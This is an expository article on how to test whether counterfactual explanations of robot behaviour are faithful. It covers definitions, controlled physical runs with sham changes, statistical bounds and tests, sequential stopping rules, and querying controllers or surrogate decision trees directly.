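# Validating the faithfulness of counterfactual explanations for robot behaviour

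## What a counterfactual explanation of a robot's decision claims

A counterfactual explanation names something that would have had to be different for a decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have secured an offer. This tells the applicant which outside fact the refusal depended on, without revealing the inner workings of the program. A counterfactual explanation of a robot's decision likewise claims that a named change to the situation would have made the robot act in a named different way.

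Suppose a robot stops before a doorway with a box in it. When a person asks why, it answers, "If the box had not been there, I would have gone through." This answer may be false even though it sounds reasonable. Its truth depends on what the robot's program would have done with no box in view, which nobody has observed.

### Fact and foil

The fact is what the robot did, which was to stop. The foil is the alternative the questioner asks about, which here is going through. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton and reports that most authors in the field find such a contrast in every why-question, even when the foil is unstated. An otherwise good answer can fail if it assumes the wrong foil. "Because of the box" satisfies a person who expected the robot to drive through, but not one who expected it to turn round and use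 another door, since the box is as good a reason for doing that as for stopping.

Miller also distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual situation. The foil is a different outcome (the robot goes through), while the counterfactual situation is one in which the supposed cause is missing (no box). A tester needs both, because the test is to change the situation and check whether the foil occurs.

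*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) phrases the question about a robot's decision as "Why A and not B?" and requires that A and B concern the same variable and cannot both be true. In its example, a robot running a memory exercise receives a wrong answer and ends the task instead of repeating the sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. A claim this exact is easy to test. The doorway sentence is vaguer, because "not there" could mean half a metre to the side or out of the building.

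### The formal statement

The controller is the program or trained network that turns sensor readings into actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, call it a policy. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, worked with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. Its controller receives 183 numbers: 180 distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures how far away the nearest object lies in each direction, and three numbers for the direction and distance of the goal. It returns two numbers, a forward speed and a turning speed, each on a scale from −1 to 1. For controllers of this kind they define a counterfactual explanation as an altered input x′ that meets two conditions:

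f(x′) ∈ B  and  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input the robot received and f is the controller, so f(x) is the action the robot took. The altered input x′ is x with some of its values changed. B is the range of actions that count as the foil, and ∈ means "lies in". The double bars stand for the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

B is a range because speeds vary continuously, and people rarely want to know why a robot did not drive at exactly 0.73. In one test, the robot had walls on both sides and the goal straight ahead, and the controller chose a forward speed of 0.964 with a slight left turn. Remman and Lekkas asked what would make it reverse, and defined "reverse" as a forward speed between −1 and 0 with a turning speed between −0.1 and 0.1. The choice of B is part of the claim. This range includes zero, so a robot that stands still counts as reversing.

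Wachter and colleagues ask for a counterfactual close to the original input, one that makes the smallest change that alters the outcome, but they leave open how to measure closeness. Suppose the distance is the sum of the changes in all the readings. If the box in the doorway covers 20 of the 180 beams and removing it lengthens each of them by a metre, the distance is 20 metres. Shifting all 180 beams by 11 centimetres gives about the same total, though the resulting readings may not correspond to any possible room. In their two tests with the physical robot, Remman and Lekkas gave closeness no weight in the search.

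An explanation is valid if the altered input, or the altered scene, produces the foil. The validity rate is the share of explanations that are valid. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, gives two versions of the criterion. The weaker one requires only that the prediction change, while the stronger one requires the desired prediction. The two versions are equivalent for a classifier with two classes. For a robot with continuous speeds, almost any explanation meets the weaker version, because almost any change in the readings will change the speed a little. The criterion therefore has to require that the robot's action fall in B.

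### Next action, behaviour and success

In the formula, the controller receives one input and returns one action. The doorway sentence claims more, since going through a doorway takes many steps, and a listener may well take it to mean that the robot would also have reached the room. Claims about the next action, the behaviour over many steps and the success of the task are separate. The table lists four possible outcomes in the invented case after somebody removes the box.

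| With the box gone, the robot … | Next action: it drives forward | Behaviour: it passes the doorway | Success: it reaches the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts forward, then backs away from the door frame | true | false | false |
| drives through and gets stuck on a carpet edge | true | true | false |
| first turns on the spot to line up, then drives through and arrives | false | true | true |
| turns round, takes another door and arrives | false | false | true |

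Querying the controller once can settle only the claim about the next action. Checking the claims about behaviour and success requires a closed-loop run, in which each action changes what the robot senses next.

A counterfactual explanation can be right about a robot's next action and still create a false expectation about what it does afterwards. Remman and Lekkas found this with a physical TurtleBot3. With a large cardboard box in front of it, the robot reversed to the left. They searched for changes that would make it drive forward instead, hoping it would crash, and the search returned counterfactuals with more obstacles in front. When they put a small box next to the large one, the robot did set off forward, but then it shuffled back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes. They conclude that an action in one step "may not predict its subsequent behavior". They report only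 one such run with one robot, which is enough to show that this can happen but not to estimate how often.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish between an action, a plan and a whole policy, and make validity depend on which of these the explanation is about. They observe that a passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to ask about a small change in the steering angle but may well ask about the route. If they are right, lay users mostly ask about behaviour, while the usual formal statement covers only a single action.

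### What the explanation changes

The doorway explanation changes the scene. Gajcin and Dusparic list other things an explanation might change, such as the robot's goal or its preference between objectives like speed and safety. In one of their examples, an autonomous taxi makes a detour to collect a second passenger. It would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the first. A similar explanation in the corridor would be "If I had been heading for the charging station, I would have turned left", which leaves the box where it is. A tester checks a scene change by moving objects and a goal change by editing the robot's instructions. The formula does not distinguish between these changes. The goal's direction and distance are among the TurtleBot3's 183 inputs, so a search could explain a stop by changing the goal unless someone rules that out.

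Other explanations change the robot's own actions. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that stays close to the recorded one and earns a higher total reward. In their example of insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, the recorded hour earned a reward of 12.8 and a slightly different series of doses earned 13.7. A robot might likewise report, "If I had backed up and come in from the left, I would have fitted past the box." That claim is about the box, the doorway and the robot's width, so it could be true even if the robot's controller would never choose those movements. Checking it means forcing the movements and watching the result.

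### How researchers produce them

The most direct method is to search over inputs. Remman and Lekkas use a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best earlier ones, to place imaginary round and rectangular obstacles around the robot until the controller's output falls within B. Other methods train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the controller, and derive the explanation from it. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses decision trees that end in linear formulas as surrogates. Love and colleagues object that explanations from surrogates can cite a variable that merely correlates with the true cause. They instead search a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. They build it from the robot's behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions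 that drives the robot. Generative models can also redraw the controller's input so that its action changes, and Gajcin and Dusparic describe how Olson and colleagues did this for Atari games. Language models can write an explanation from a description of the robot's program and state, but nothing guarantees that the text matches the reasoning behind the robot's decision.

### Faithfulness and what people confuse with it

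*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation of a robot's decisions is faithful to the extent that it matches how the robot really makes them. Some authors call this "correctness" or "fidelity".

Suppose the invented robot stopped because a dark rubber strip on the threshold gives its floor sensor the same reading as a drop, and the box had no influence. The explanation that cites the box is then unfaithful but just as plausible as before. An implausible explanation can also be faithful. The prediction that an extra obstacle in front would send the TurtleBot3 forward seemed illogical to Remman and Lekkas, but the robot's first movement matched it. Sensible people would have misjudged both explanations.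 Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could see whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), one way of prompting language models made their counterfactuals about their own decisions agree better with human reasoning but also made them less faithful.

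Validity is evidence of faithfulness but does not prove it. If the robot goes through the doorway once the box is gone, the box may have mattered as an obstacle, or it may have hidden a marker on the door frame that the robot steers by. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) likewise cautions that a successful counterfactual "does not by itself prove a unique cause" or a rule that holds elsewhere. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A person who hears about the box will expect the robot to pass any clear doorway, and if the marker was the cause, that prediction will fail at doorways without one.

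Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no, because an explanation always leaves something out. A method might explain a robot's decisions faithfully in plain corridors but poorly next to glass walls.

A counterfactual explanation can be true without staying close to the original situation. "If this had been an empty car park, I would have driven on" is probably true but nearly useless, because it changes so much at once. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. When language models explained their own predictions, the counterfactuals they gave were typically valid but changed far more than they needed to.

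Realism is a separate property from faithfulness. When Remman and Lekkas applied DiCE, a general-purpose search tool for counterfactuals, to LiDAR data, the altered readings looked like noise because the tool ignored the fact that neighbouring beams usually hit the same object. Such readings can still be true of the controller, in the sense that it reverses when it receives them. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal explanation in robotics, notes the usual emphasis on altered states and actions that are both physically possible. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) makes a realistic image one of the conditions of faithfulness. For robots it is more useful to keep the two separate, because a tester can sometimes confirm an input's effect by feeding it to the controller even when nobody can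 set up the scene it describes.

### The harm in a false explanation

An engineer who believes the box explanation might reduce the distance the robot keeps from obstacles. The robot would then pass closer to every box in the building and still stop at the rubber strip. A user who believes it would clear the corridor, send the robot off with a delivery and later find it stopped at the threshold. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge relies on a program's forecast of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the program's real reasoning.

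The evidence for these harms is mostly indirect. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) starts from the observation that wrong ideas about a robot's capacities make its behaviour harder to predict and lead to failures of communication, but the study asked what explanations people expect and did not give them false ones. For engineers, Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. Gajcin and Dusparic add that a person who acts on a counterfactual and does not get the promised outcome has wasted the effort, and may trust the system less afterwards.

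## Turning the explanation into a test: prediction, controls and number of runs

An engineer can test whether the box made the robot stop by removing the box and watching what the robot does. Before the first run, the engineer writes down what the robot will do if the explanation is true and what result would show it to be false. Otherwise, if the robot drives up to the clear doorway, waits a minute and then edges through, people could disagree about whether that result supports the explanation.

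Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, say that experimenters should write down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting positions before any test of a learned controller. They warn against running the robot until enough runs have gone well, because the usual uncertainty calculations don't hold for runs collected that way.

### The written prediction

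Suppose the doorway is 100 cm wide, the robot 40 cm and the box 30 cm, and the box stands at the left edge of the opening. The plan might read as follows.

| Item | Entry for the doorway |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "If the box had not been there, I would have gone through." "There" means anywhere in the doorway. |
| Change | Carry the box out of the corridor, where the robot cannot see it. |
| Keep fixed | Starting position and heading (tape on the floor), destination, angle of the door, lighting, floor strip, furniture, version of the controller. Restart the robot before each run so that it keeps no map from the last one. |
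| Predicted action | The whole robot crosses the threshold and gets at least 20 cm beyond it. |
| Time window | 30 seconds from the moment the robot receives its destination. |
| Runs | Ten in the original scene, ten in the altered scene, ten with a sham change. |
| Refuted if | The robot crosses in five or fewer altered runs, or in five or more sham runs. |
| Supported if | The robot crosses more often in the altered scene than in each of the other two, with p below 0.025 for each comparison (Fisher's exact test). |
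| No verdict if | The robot crosses in five or more original runs, so that there is no stable stop to explain, or the result meets neither rule above. |

The test can count crossings because the gap beside the box leaves the robot room to pass. If the box filled the doorway, the robot could not cross in the original scene whatever its controller decided, and counting crossings would only show that the box was blocking the way. The tester would then have to score the decision itself, such as by checking whether the controller commands a forward speed in the first two seconds.

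A search method already has a tolerance, the target range B. When Remman and Lekkas looked for scenes that would make the TurtleBot3 drive forward, they defined "forward" as a speed between 0.6 and 1.0 with any turning speed. A tester can copy those bounds into the plan. A robot that crept forward at 0.5 would count against the explanation, and one that set off fast in a tight curve would count for it. Explanations in words have no such bounds, so the tester has to choose them, and roboticists' choices vary widely. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that 98 state a success criterion but no two state the same one. One requires the hand to hold an object up for 20 seconds, another for half a second.

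The time allowed for a run can also decide the result. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a group at Toyota Research Institute had robot arms turn a mug the right way up. The arms succeeded more often with real mugs than in simulation, the reverse of what the team expected. Simulated runs ended at a fixed time limit, but a person decided when to end each physical run. When the team cut the physical runs off at the simulator's limit, the success rate with real mugs was similarly low.

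The threshold of five for refutation rests on a judgement that the explanation should hold at least 80% of the time. Physical robots are too variable to take "I would have gone through" literally, as meaning that the robot crosses every time, because one failure would then refute it. A robot that crosses 80% of the time has only about a 3% chance of crossing five or fewer times in ten runs. A stricter tester could require 95%, as long as they write that figure into the plan before the runs.

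### Original scene, altered scene and sham change

Running the robot with the box removed tests the explanation's prediction that it will not stop at the threshold. If the floor strip caused the original stop, the robot will stop there again, and the explanation fails.

Rerunning the original scene shows whether the robot would have crossed even with the box there. It may have stopped the first time because of a passing shadow, and usually drives round the box. In that case, a tester who didn't rerun the original scene would attribute a chance difference to the removal of the box.

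The sham change is similar in size to the real one but should not affect the robot's behaviour if the explanation is true. Here the tester moves the box from the left edge of the doorway to the right edge. The gap stays the same width, so the robot should still stop. Moving the box against the corridor wall would not work as a control because it would clear the doorway. The explanation would then predict a crossing, as it does when the tester removes the box from the building.

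Sham runs test whether almost any disturbance would have set the robot moving. The TRI team found a controller that behaved somewhat like this. In 89 of 200 simulated runs of a cup task, the robot never left its starting pose, but the team saw no freezing when it ran the task under deliberately changed conditions. A counterfactual explanation that named any one of those changes might have passed a simple before-and-after test, whether or not that change mattered.

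The sham change also helps if the robot stopped because the box hid a marker, here on the left door frame. Removing the box or moving it to the right uncovers the marker, so the robot will cross in both scenes. The sham runs will then show that an obstacle in the doorway was not enough to stop it. But a sham change rules out only the causes that it affects in the same way as the real change. If the robot steers by a poster in the room beyond, and the box hides the poster from either position, the robot will stop in the sham runs and cross in the altered ones, so the false explanation will pass the test.

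### Order of runs and scoring

If the tester does all the original runs in the morning and all the altered runs in the afternoon, anything else that changed in between could also explain a difference in the results. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that one of their controllers folded a shirt successfully in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganised, it succeeded in 0 of 8 runs from the same starting arrangements, although nobody had meant to change anything relevant. They therefore recommend interleaving the conditions within one session.

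The TRI team grouped its runs into bundles. Each bundle used one starting arrangement and included every controller once, in random order. Between runs, the evaluator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. For the doorway, each bundle would contain one original run, one altered run and one sham run, so ten bundles would make up the 30 runs. The tester should also lift the box and put it down again before the original runs, so that all three scenes involve the same handling.

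The starting arrangement needs this care because it can matter more than the condition under test. In the shirt-folding trials that Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe, two controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. If one controller had been tested mainly from the easy arrangements and the other mainly from the hard ones, their success rates would have differed greatly because of the arrangements alone.

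Scoring is another source of bias. Three of the same authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of them judged the run a failure and the third a success. They advise having the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria, and having someone else score the runs without knowing which condition is running.

Keeping the scorer ignorant is easy when the conditions are two controllers, since they look alike from outside. It is harder when the conditions are scenes, because anyone in the corridor can see whether the box is there. One solution is to let one person arrange the scene while another scores a plot of the robot's path with the box left out. Another is to let a program do the scoring. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time. If d is the distance in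 metres between the threshold and the robot's rear edge, positive once the robot has passed, the doorway criterion becomes:

◇[0, 30] (d > 0.2)

The diamond means "at some moment", and the brackets give the time window in seconds. The formula also gives a margin, the largest value of d during the run minus 0.2. A robot that stops with its rear edge 10 cm past the threshold gets −0.1, and one that stays at its starting point two metres short of it gets −2.2. Both runs fail, but the margin shows how close each came to succeeding.

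When people must score runs by eye, having others rescore some of them can show how reliable the scores are. The TRI team had different people check about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs. These checkers disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases, and with the original answers to more detailed questions in 6.25%.

### Choosing which explanations to test

A tester who wants to judge an explanation method, rather than a single explanation, has to choose which of its explanations to test. Testing only the plausible ones would measure how often plausible explanations are valid, but it would leave the strange ones, which may be the false ones, untested.

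Remman and Lekkas generated ten counterfactuals for an open room, showed four and placed a cardboard box to match one of them. They also chose which counterfactual to rebuild in the scene meant to make the robot crash. Selecting cases this way is reasonable in a demonstration of a new method, but it means that their physical runs, which are also few, cannot give a validity rate.

The tester lists all the decisions of interest, such as every stop the robot made in a week, and picks 30 at random. The method then explains each of them once. Ten explanations of a single stop would be less informative than explanations of ten different stops, because they share a scene and may all be right or wrong together. Some explanations will be impossible to stage, such as one that requires removing a supporting wall. The tester should report how many there were rather than replace them, because replacements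 would bias the sample towards changes that are easy to make.

### What a perfect record shows

Suppose the robot crosses in every altered run. If its true rate of crossing is p, the chance of n crossings in n independent runs is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were lower than this, a perfect record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this value a one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate.

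| Successes | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 29 of 29 | 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 5% | 37% | 55% | 74% | 86% | 90% | 95% |

Some physical tests include only one successful run, which excludes only success rates below 5%. A single failure also reduces the lower bound substantially, to 61% for 9 successes in 10 runs.

These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, the standard exact method for success rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends them or the similar Wilson intervals when a rate is close to 0 or 1. The more familiar plus-or-minus formula is unreliable there, and for ten successes in ten runs it gives a margin of zero. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. If the number is 0.5, ten successes in ten runs give a lower bound of 79% instead of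 74%. The drawback is that two testers with identical records can report different bounds.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues give the example of light fading at sunset, which breaks the assumption. Memory can break it too. A robot that keeps its map between runs may go on avoiding a box that is no longer there, in which case ten runs would repeat the same mistake. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot does a series of factory jobs without a reset in between, has the same problem. Each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs, so the analysis has to treat the whole run as the unit or allow for the links between jobs. Repeating a simulation with no randomness also adds no information, because every repetition gives the same result.

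### Comparing two scenes

A high rate of crossing in the altered scene means little if the robot crosses just as often with the box in place. Suppose it crosses in 9 of 10 altered runs and 2 of 10 original runs. Fisher's exact test assumes that the scene makes no difference, so the robot would have crossed in the same 11 runs whichever scene the tester had set up, and only the random order decided which of those runs were altered. Eleven crossings can be spread over 20 runs in 167,960 ways. In 460 of them, nine or more crossings fall among the altered runs, and in another 460 the split is at least as lopsided the other way. The two-sided p-value is therefore 920/167,960, or about 0.005.

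A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a split. It is not the probability that the explanation is false, and it does not identify what caused the difference. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the shirt-folding controller's results before and after the laboratory's reorganisation (13 of 20 against 0 of 8), although nobody had changed the controller.

With three runs in each scene, even a perfect result is weak evidence. There are only 20 ways of placing three crossings among six runs, and two of them are as lopsided as 3 of 3 against 0 of 3, so p is 0.10. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least four runs in each scene, and with four, all eight must go as predicted. Barnard's test, which does not hold the total number of crossings fixed, gives a p of 0.03 for the same three-run result. Since the choice of test can change the conclusion, the written plan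 should name the test.

The altered-scene runs must also be compared with the sham runs. If the robot crossed in 3 of 10 sham runs, the altered scene's 9 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.02. If it crossed in 7 of 10, the p-value is about 0.58, and the explanation is refuted under the plan's rule. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, so the plan splits the usual significance threshold of 0.05 into 0.025 for each comparison (a Bonferroni correction).

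Vincent and colleagues point out that tests such as Fisher's show which of two success rates is higher but not how high either is. A report should therefore give the counts and bounds for each scene along with the p-value. The counts are needed because percentages alone don't show how many runs were made. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared one controller that succeeded in 15 of 18 runs with another that succeeded in 11 of 17, and estimated an 11% probability that the second was actually better. With the same percentages and ten times as many runs, that probability would have been close to zero.

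Detecting a small difference in success rate takes far more runs than most laboratories can carry out. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin of error for ten runs at about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a scene change on a physical robot that put a carrot on a plate. The robot succeeded in 68% of 100 runs when distracting objects were present a fifth of the time, and in 59% of 100 runs when they were present two-fifths of the time. These were too few runs to establish that the success rates differed. They calculate that if the true rates equal those percentages, a test would have to allow for about 500 runs per condition to detect the difference reliably.

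Counterfactual explanations usually predict a much larger change, from nearly always stopping to nearly always crossing. Ten runs per scene can be enough to confirm a change of that size, but they are too few when the named cause only makes the robot somewhat more likely to stop.

### One explanation many times, or many explanations once

A tester with time for 29 altered runs could use them all to test the doorway explanation. If all 29 succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that this change to this scene produces the foil at least 90% of the time. The result does not show whether the next explanation the method gives is faithful.

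The tester could also draw 29 explanations at random and try each once. If all 29 succeed, the method's validity rate is at least 90% for decisions of the kind sampled. One run per explanation is too few to tell how reliable any particular explanation is. This broad sample is what somebody needs when deciding whether to install the explanation method, but an engineer who is about to change the robot because of one explanation needs repeated runs of that explanation.

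Mixed designs are possible, but their results are easy to miscount. Suppose a tester tries ten explanations three times each, and seven succeed every time while three fail every time. The formula gives a lower bound of about 53% for 21 successes in 30 runs. But the repetitions added no information about the method, because each explanation behaved the same way every time. The relevant count is 7 of 10, with a lower bound of 39%.

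### Stopping early

If a test is designed for a fixed number of runs, stopping early or adding runs after looking at the results raises the risk of a false alarm, because each extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce a small p-value. Physical runs are slow, so an experimenter may want to stop after six of the ten runs in a scene if the answer seems clear, or add a few if all ten are inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues simulated controllers with equal success rates and applied Barnard's test after every run. The false alarm rate rose above the 5% limit that the test is supposed to guarantee.

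Their own method, STEP, lets the tester check the results after each pair of runs. The tester first chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 5%, and the largest number of runs the budget permits. STEP divides the 5% evenly over all the possible stopping points and calculates, before the first run, which counts are lopsided enough to justify stopping at each one. The tester stops with a verdict as soon as the counts are lopsided enough. If the budget runs out first, there is no verdict. In their trials, STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential methods.

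In one physical comparison, which closely resembles a test of an altered scene, a robot cleaned up spills in 80% of 50 runs with the towel and mug it knew from training, and in 28% of 50 runs with a different towel and mug. A later analysis of the recorded results showed that STEP and two older sequential methods would each have detected the difference after 7 to 14 runs per scene.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the approach to graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that the robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of runs it multiplies the total by

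1 + ξ (r₁ − r₀)

where, for the doorway, r₁ would be the score in the altered scene and r₀ the score in the original. The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it from earlier runs only. The tester stops when the total reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the altered scene is no better than the original, the chance that the total ever gets that far is at most 5%. With ξ held at 0.5 for illustration, a series of pairs in which the robot crosses only in the altered scene multiplies the total by 1.5 each time. It stands at about 17 after seven pairs and passes 20 on the eighth. On existing evaluation data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number.

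Graded scores require fewer runs because they include partial progress, but this can be a disadvantage when testing an explanation. If the robot regularly drives up to the threshold and stops there when the box is removed, its score will be higher than in the original scene, and the test may show a difference. The explanation was that the robot would go through, so crossing the threshold has to remain the main outcome.

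*AnyRank* (2026) offers a less wasteful alternative to the Bonferroni correction for testers who want a separate verdict on each of several explanations. The method was built to rank several controllers, and it shifts the allowance for false alarms between comparisons as results come in, instead of giving each comparison a fixed share.

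## Putting the altered input to the controller

Thirty runs in a corridor can take a whole day, but a tester can check a claim about the robot's next action at a desk, because the controller is a program that returns an action for any input of the right size. For the doorway, the tester takes the laser readings from the moment the robot stopped, replaces those that came from the box with the distances to whatever lay behind it, and runs the controller on the result. If the action falls in the target range B, the explanation is valid for the next action. This direct query requires the least effort of any test of a counterfactual explanation, and it cannot damage anything.

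The tester should first feed in the unaltered readings and check that the controller returns the action the robot took. If it doesn't, the setup is wrong, perhaps in the program version or the units. The TurtleBot3 controller that Remman and Lekkas studied expects every input scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so entering a distance as 2.5 metres would produce an arbitrary action. They gave the controller no memory, to keep the training simple, so its action depends on a single set of readings. If a controller does have memory and the box was in view for several seconds before the robot stopped, the tester has to remove the box from that whole stretch of the recording.

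### When a direct query can refute an explanation

A direct query is informative if the explanation could have been wrong about the controller. This is the case when a person proposes the change, as in *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020). The robot was a Husky, a four-wheeled vehicle, on a simulated oil platform. A neural network trained on an operator's driving used an overhead picture to predict the robot's positions over the next five seconds, and the robot steered by these predictions. The operator had always made a U-turn when a green barrier blocked the passage, and the network predicted one too. With the barrier erased from the picture, the predicted positions continued along the passage. The explanation that the barrier caused the U-turn could have failed this test, for instance if the network had learned to turn at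 some marking on the floor.

Smith and Ramamoorthy also describe pasting other objects into the picture and getting a new prediction each time. Trying changes until one works is a good way to find an explanation, but the change that works has already passed the direct query, so repeating the query would not test it further.

Automated searches do the same on a larger scale. The genetic algorithm that Remman and Lekkas use runs the controller on every candidate scene, up to about 10,000 times in one search, and favours candidates whose action lies in or near B. Any explanation it returns with an action in B will pass a direct query by construction. A 100% validity rate for such a method shows only that its searches succeeded. Repeating the query can still catch a copying error, or a search that ran out of generations and returned a scene whose action is near B but outside it.

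An explanation that passes by construction may well be true. If the search found readings at which the controller reverses, the controller does reverse at those readings. But the search does not show whether any scene would produce those readings, what the robot would do afterwards, or whether an explanation such as "if there was an obstacle on the left" holds for obstacles the search never tried.

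A test must therefore use something beyond the model that produced the explanation. If the explanation came from a surrogate, the tester queries the real controller. If it came from a search on the real controller, the tester needs new inputs, a simulation or the physical robot.

| Where the explanation came from | Can a direct query of the real controller refute it? |
|---|---|
| A person, a language model or a causal model | Yes |
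| A search on a surrogate | Yes, because the controller may act differently from the surrogate |
| A search on the controller that accepts only actions in B | Only if the software or the copying went wrong |
| A search on the controller that weighs the foil against other aims | Yes, because the search may have settled for less than the foil |

### Trees that imitate a controller

Searching the real controller can be slow. The two searches behind Remman and Lekkas's physical tests took about 205 and 40 seconds. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* uses linear model trees as surrogates for the controller and reports average times of 0.21 seconds for one simulated system and 0.036 seconds for another. A linear model tree sorts each input by yes-or-no comparisons, each on one input value, to a leaf, where a linear formula gives the action.

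One of the two systems is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a neural network keeps upright by applying a turning force. The tree that imitates this network has 220 leaves. The other system is a vessel docking in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. Its network receives the vessel's position relative to the berth, its heading and velocities, and the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. The network sets the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them, and its tree has 312 leaves.

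*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) built the docking tree from runs of the network from 800 starting points and kept 150 others for testing. The tree's average error was between about 1.3% and 2.2% of each output's range. For one thruster, which delivers between −70 and 100 kilonewtons, the average error was 3.55 kilonewtons. An earlier tree, from *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022), had 681 leaves and average errors of 7.6% to 9.3%. The later tree is smaller and more accurate because its builders fixed the order in which it uses the inputs, with position and heading first, then obstacles, then velocity.

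These averages are a weak guide to the error at an altered input. They come from states that the network passed through on its way to the berth, and an altered input may lie far from all of them. The errors also vary, with a standard deviation of 7.78 kilonewtons for the same thruster. The tree's output can jump at the border between two leaves, where the network's output may change smoothly, and a search for the closest input in another leaf will tend to end near such a border. When the trees steered the vessel themselves, they did worse than the network. A 467-leaf tree hit the edge of the harbour on a difficult approach that the network completed.

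The real-time method allows for these errors by using the tree only to locate the altered input. It starts with the leaves nearest to the current one. In each leaf, it looks for an input that changes only a few of the original values, and only slightly, but yields a very different action. It then feeds this input to the real network and reports the network's action. The paper calls the resulting explanation "necessarily true" because the network would take that action in that state.

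But the explanation may not answer the question. Suppose someone asks why a thruster delivered 10 kilonewtons and not 40. The tree finds a state for which it predicts 40, but the network returns 22 for that state. The force would indeed have been 22 in that state, but the foil, 40 kilonewtons, has not occurred. A tester can calculate a validity rate by counting how often the network produces the foil, and that rate could be low. The paper reports computing times but no such count.

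Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, is sceptical of using surrogates for explanations. Attackers use them successfully because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task, but an explanation has to be faithful to the particular model that made the decision.

### Input values that depend on one another

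The real network returns an action even for a state that cannot exist. The pendulum's network receives the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the rod's free end, which always lies on a circle. If the rod is one metre long and its end is at (0.6, 0.8), changing only the horizontal coordinate to 0.5 describes a rod 94 centimetres long. At that height, the horizontal coordinate can only be 0.6 or −0.6. Searching for counterfactuals that change few values tends to produce impossible states like this one, and querying the network directly will not expose them.

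The real-time paper offers two remedies. The first replaces the two coordinates with the rod's angle, which can take any value. After this change, the tree always gave possible states for the pendulum. The second adds the equation of the circle to the search as a constraint, which can make the search harder.

Neither remedy is easy to apply to the vessel. In a fixed harbour, the vessel's position determines both its distance from the berth and its distance from the nearest obstacle. An explanation that changes one distance but not the other may not match any position in the harbour. The paper concedes that independent inputs would be much harder to find for the vessel, and that in some systems nobody knows all the dependencies.

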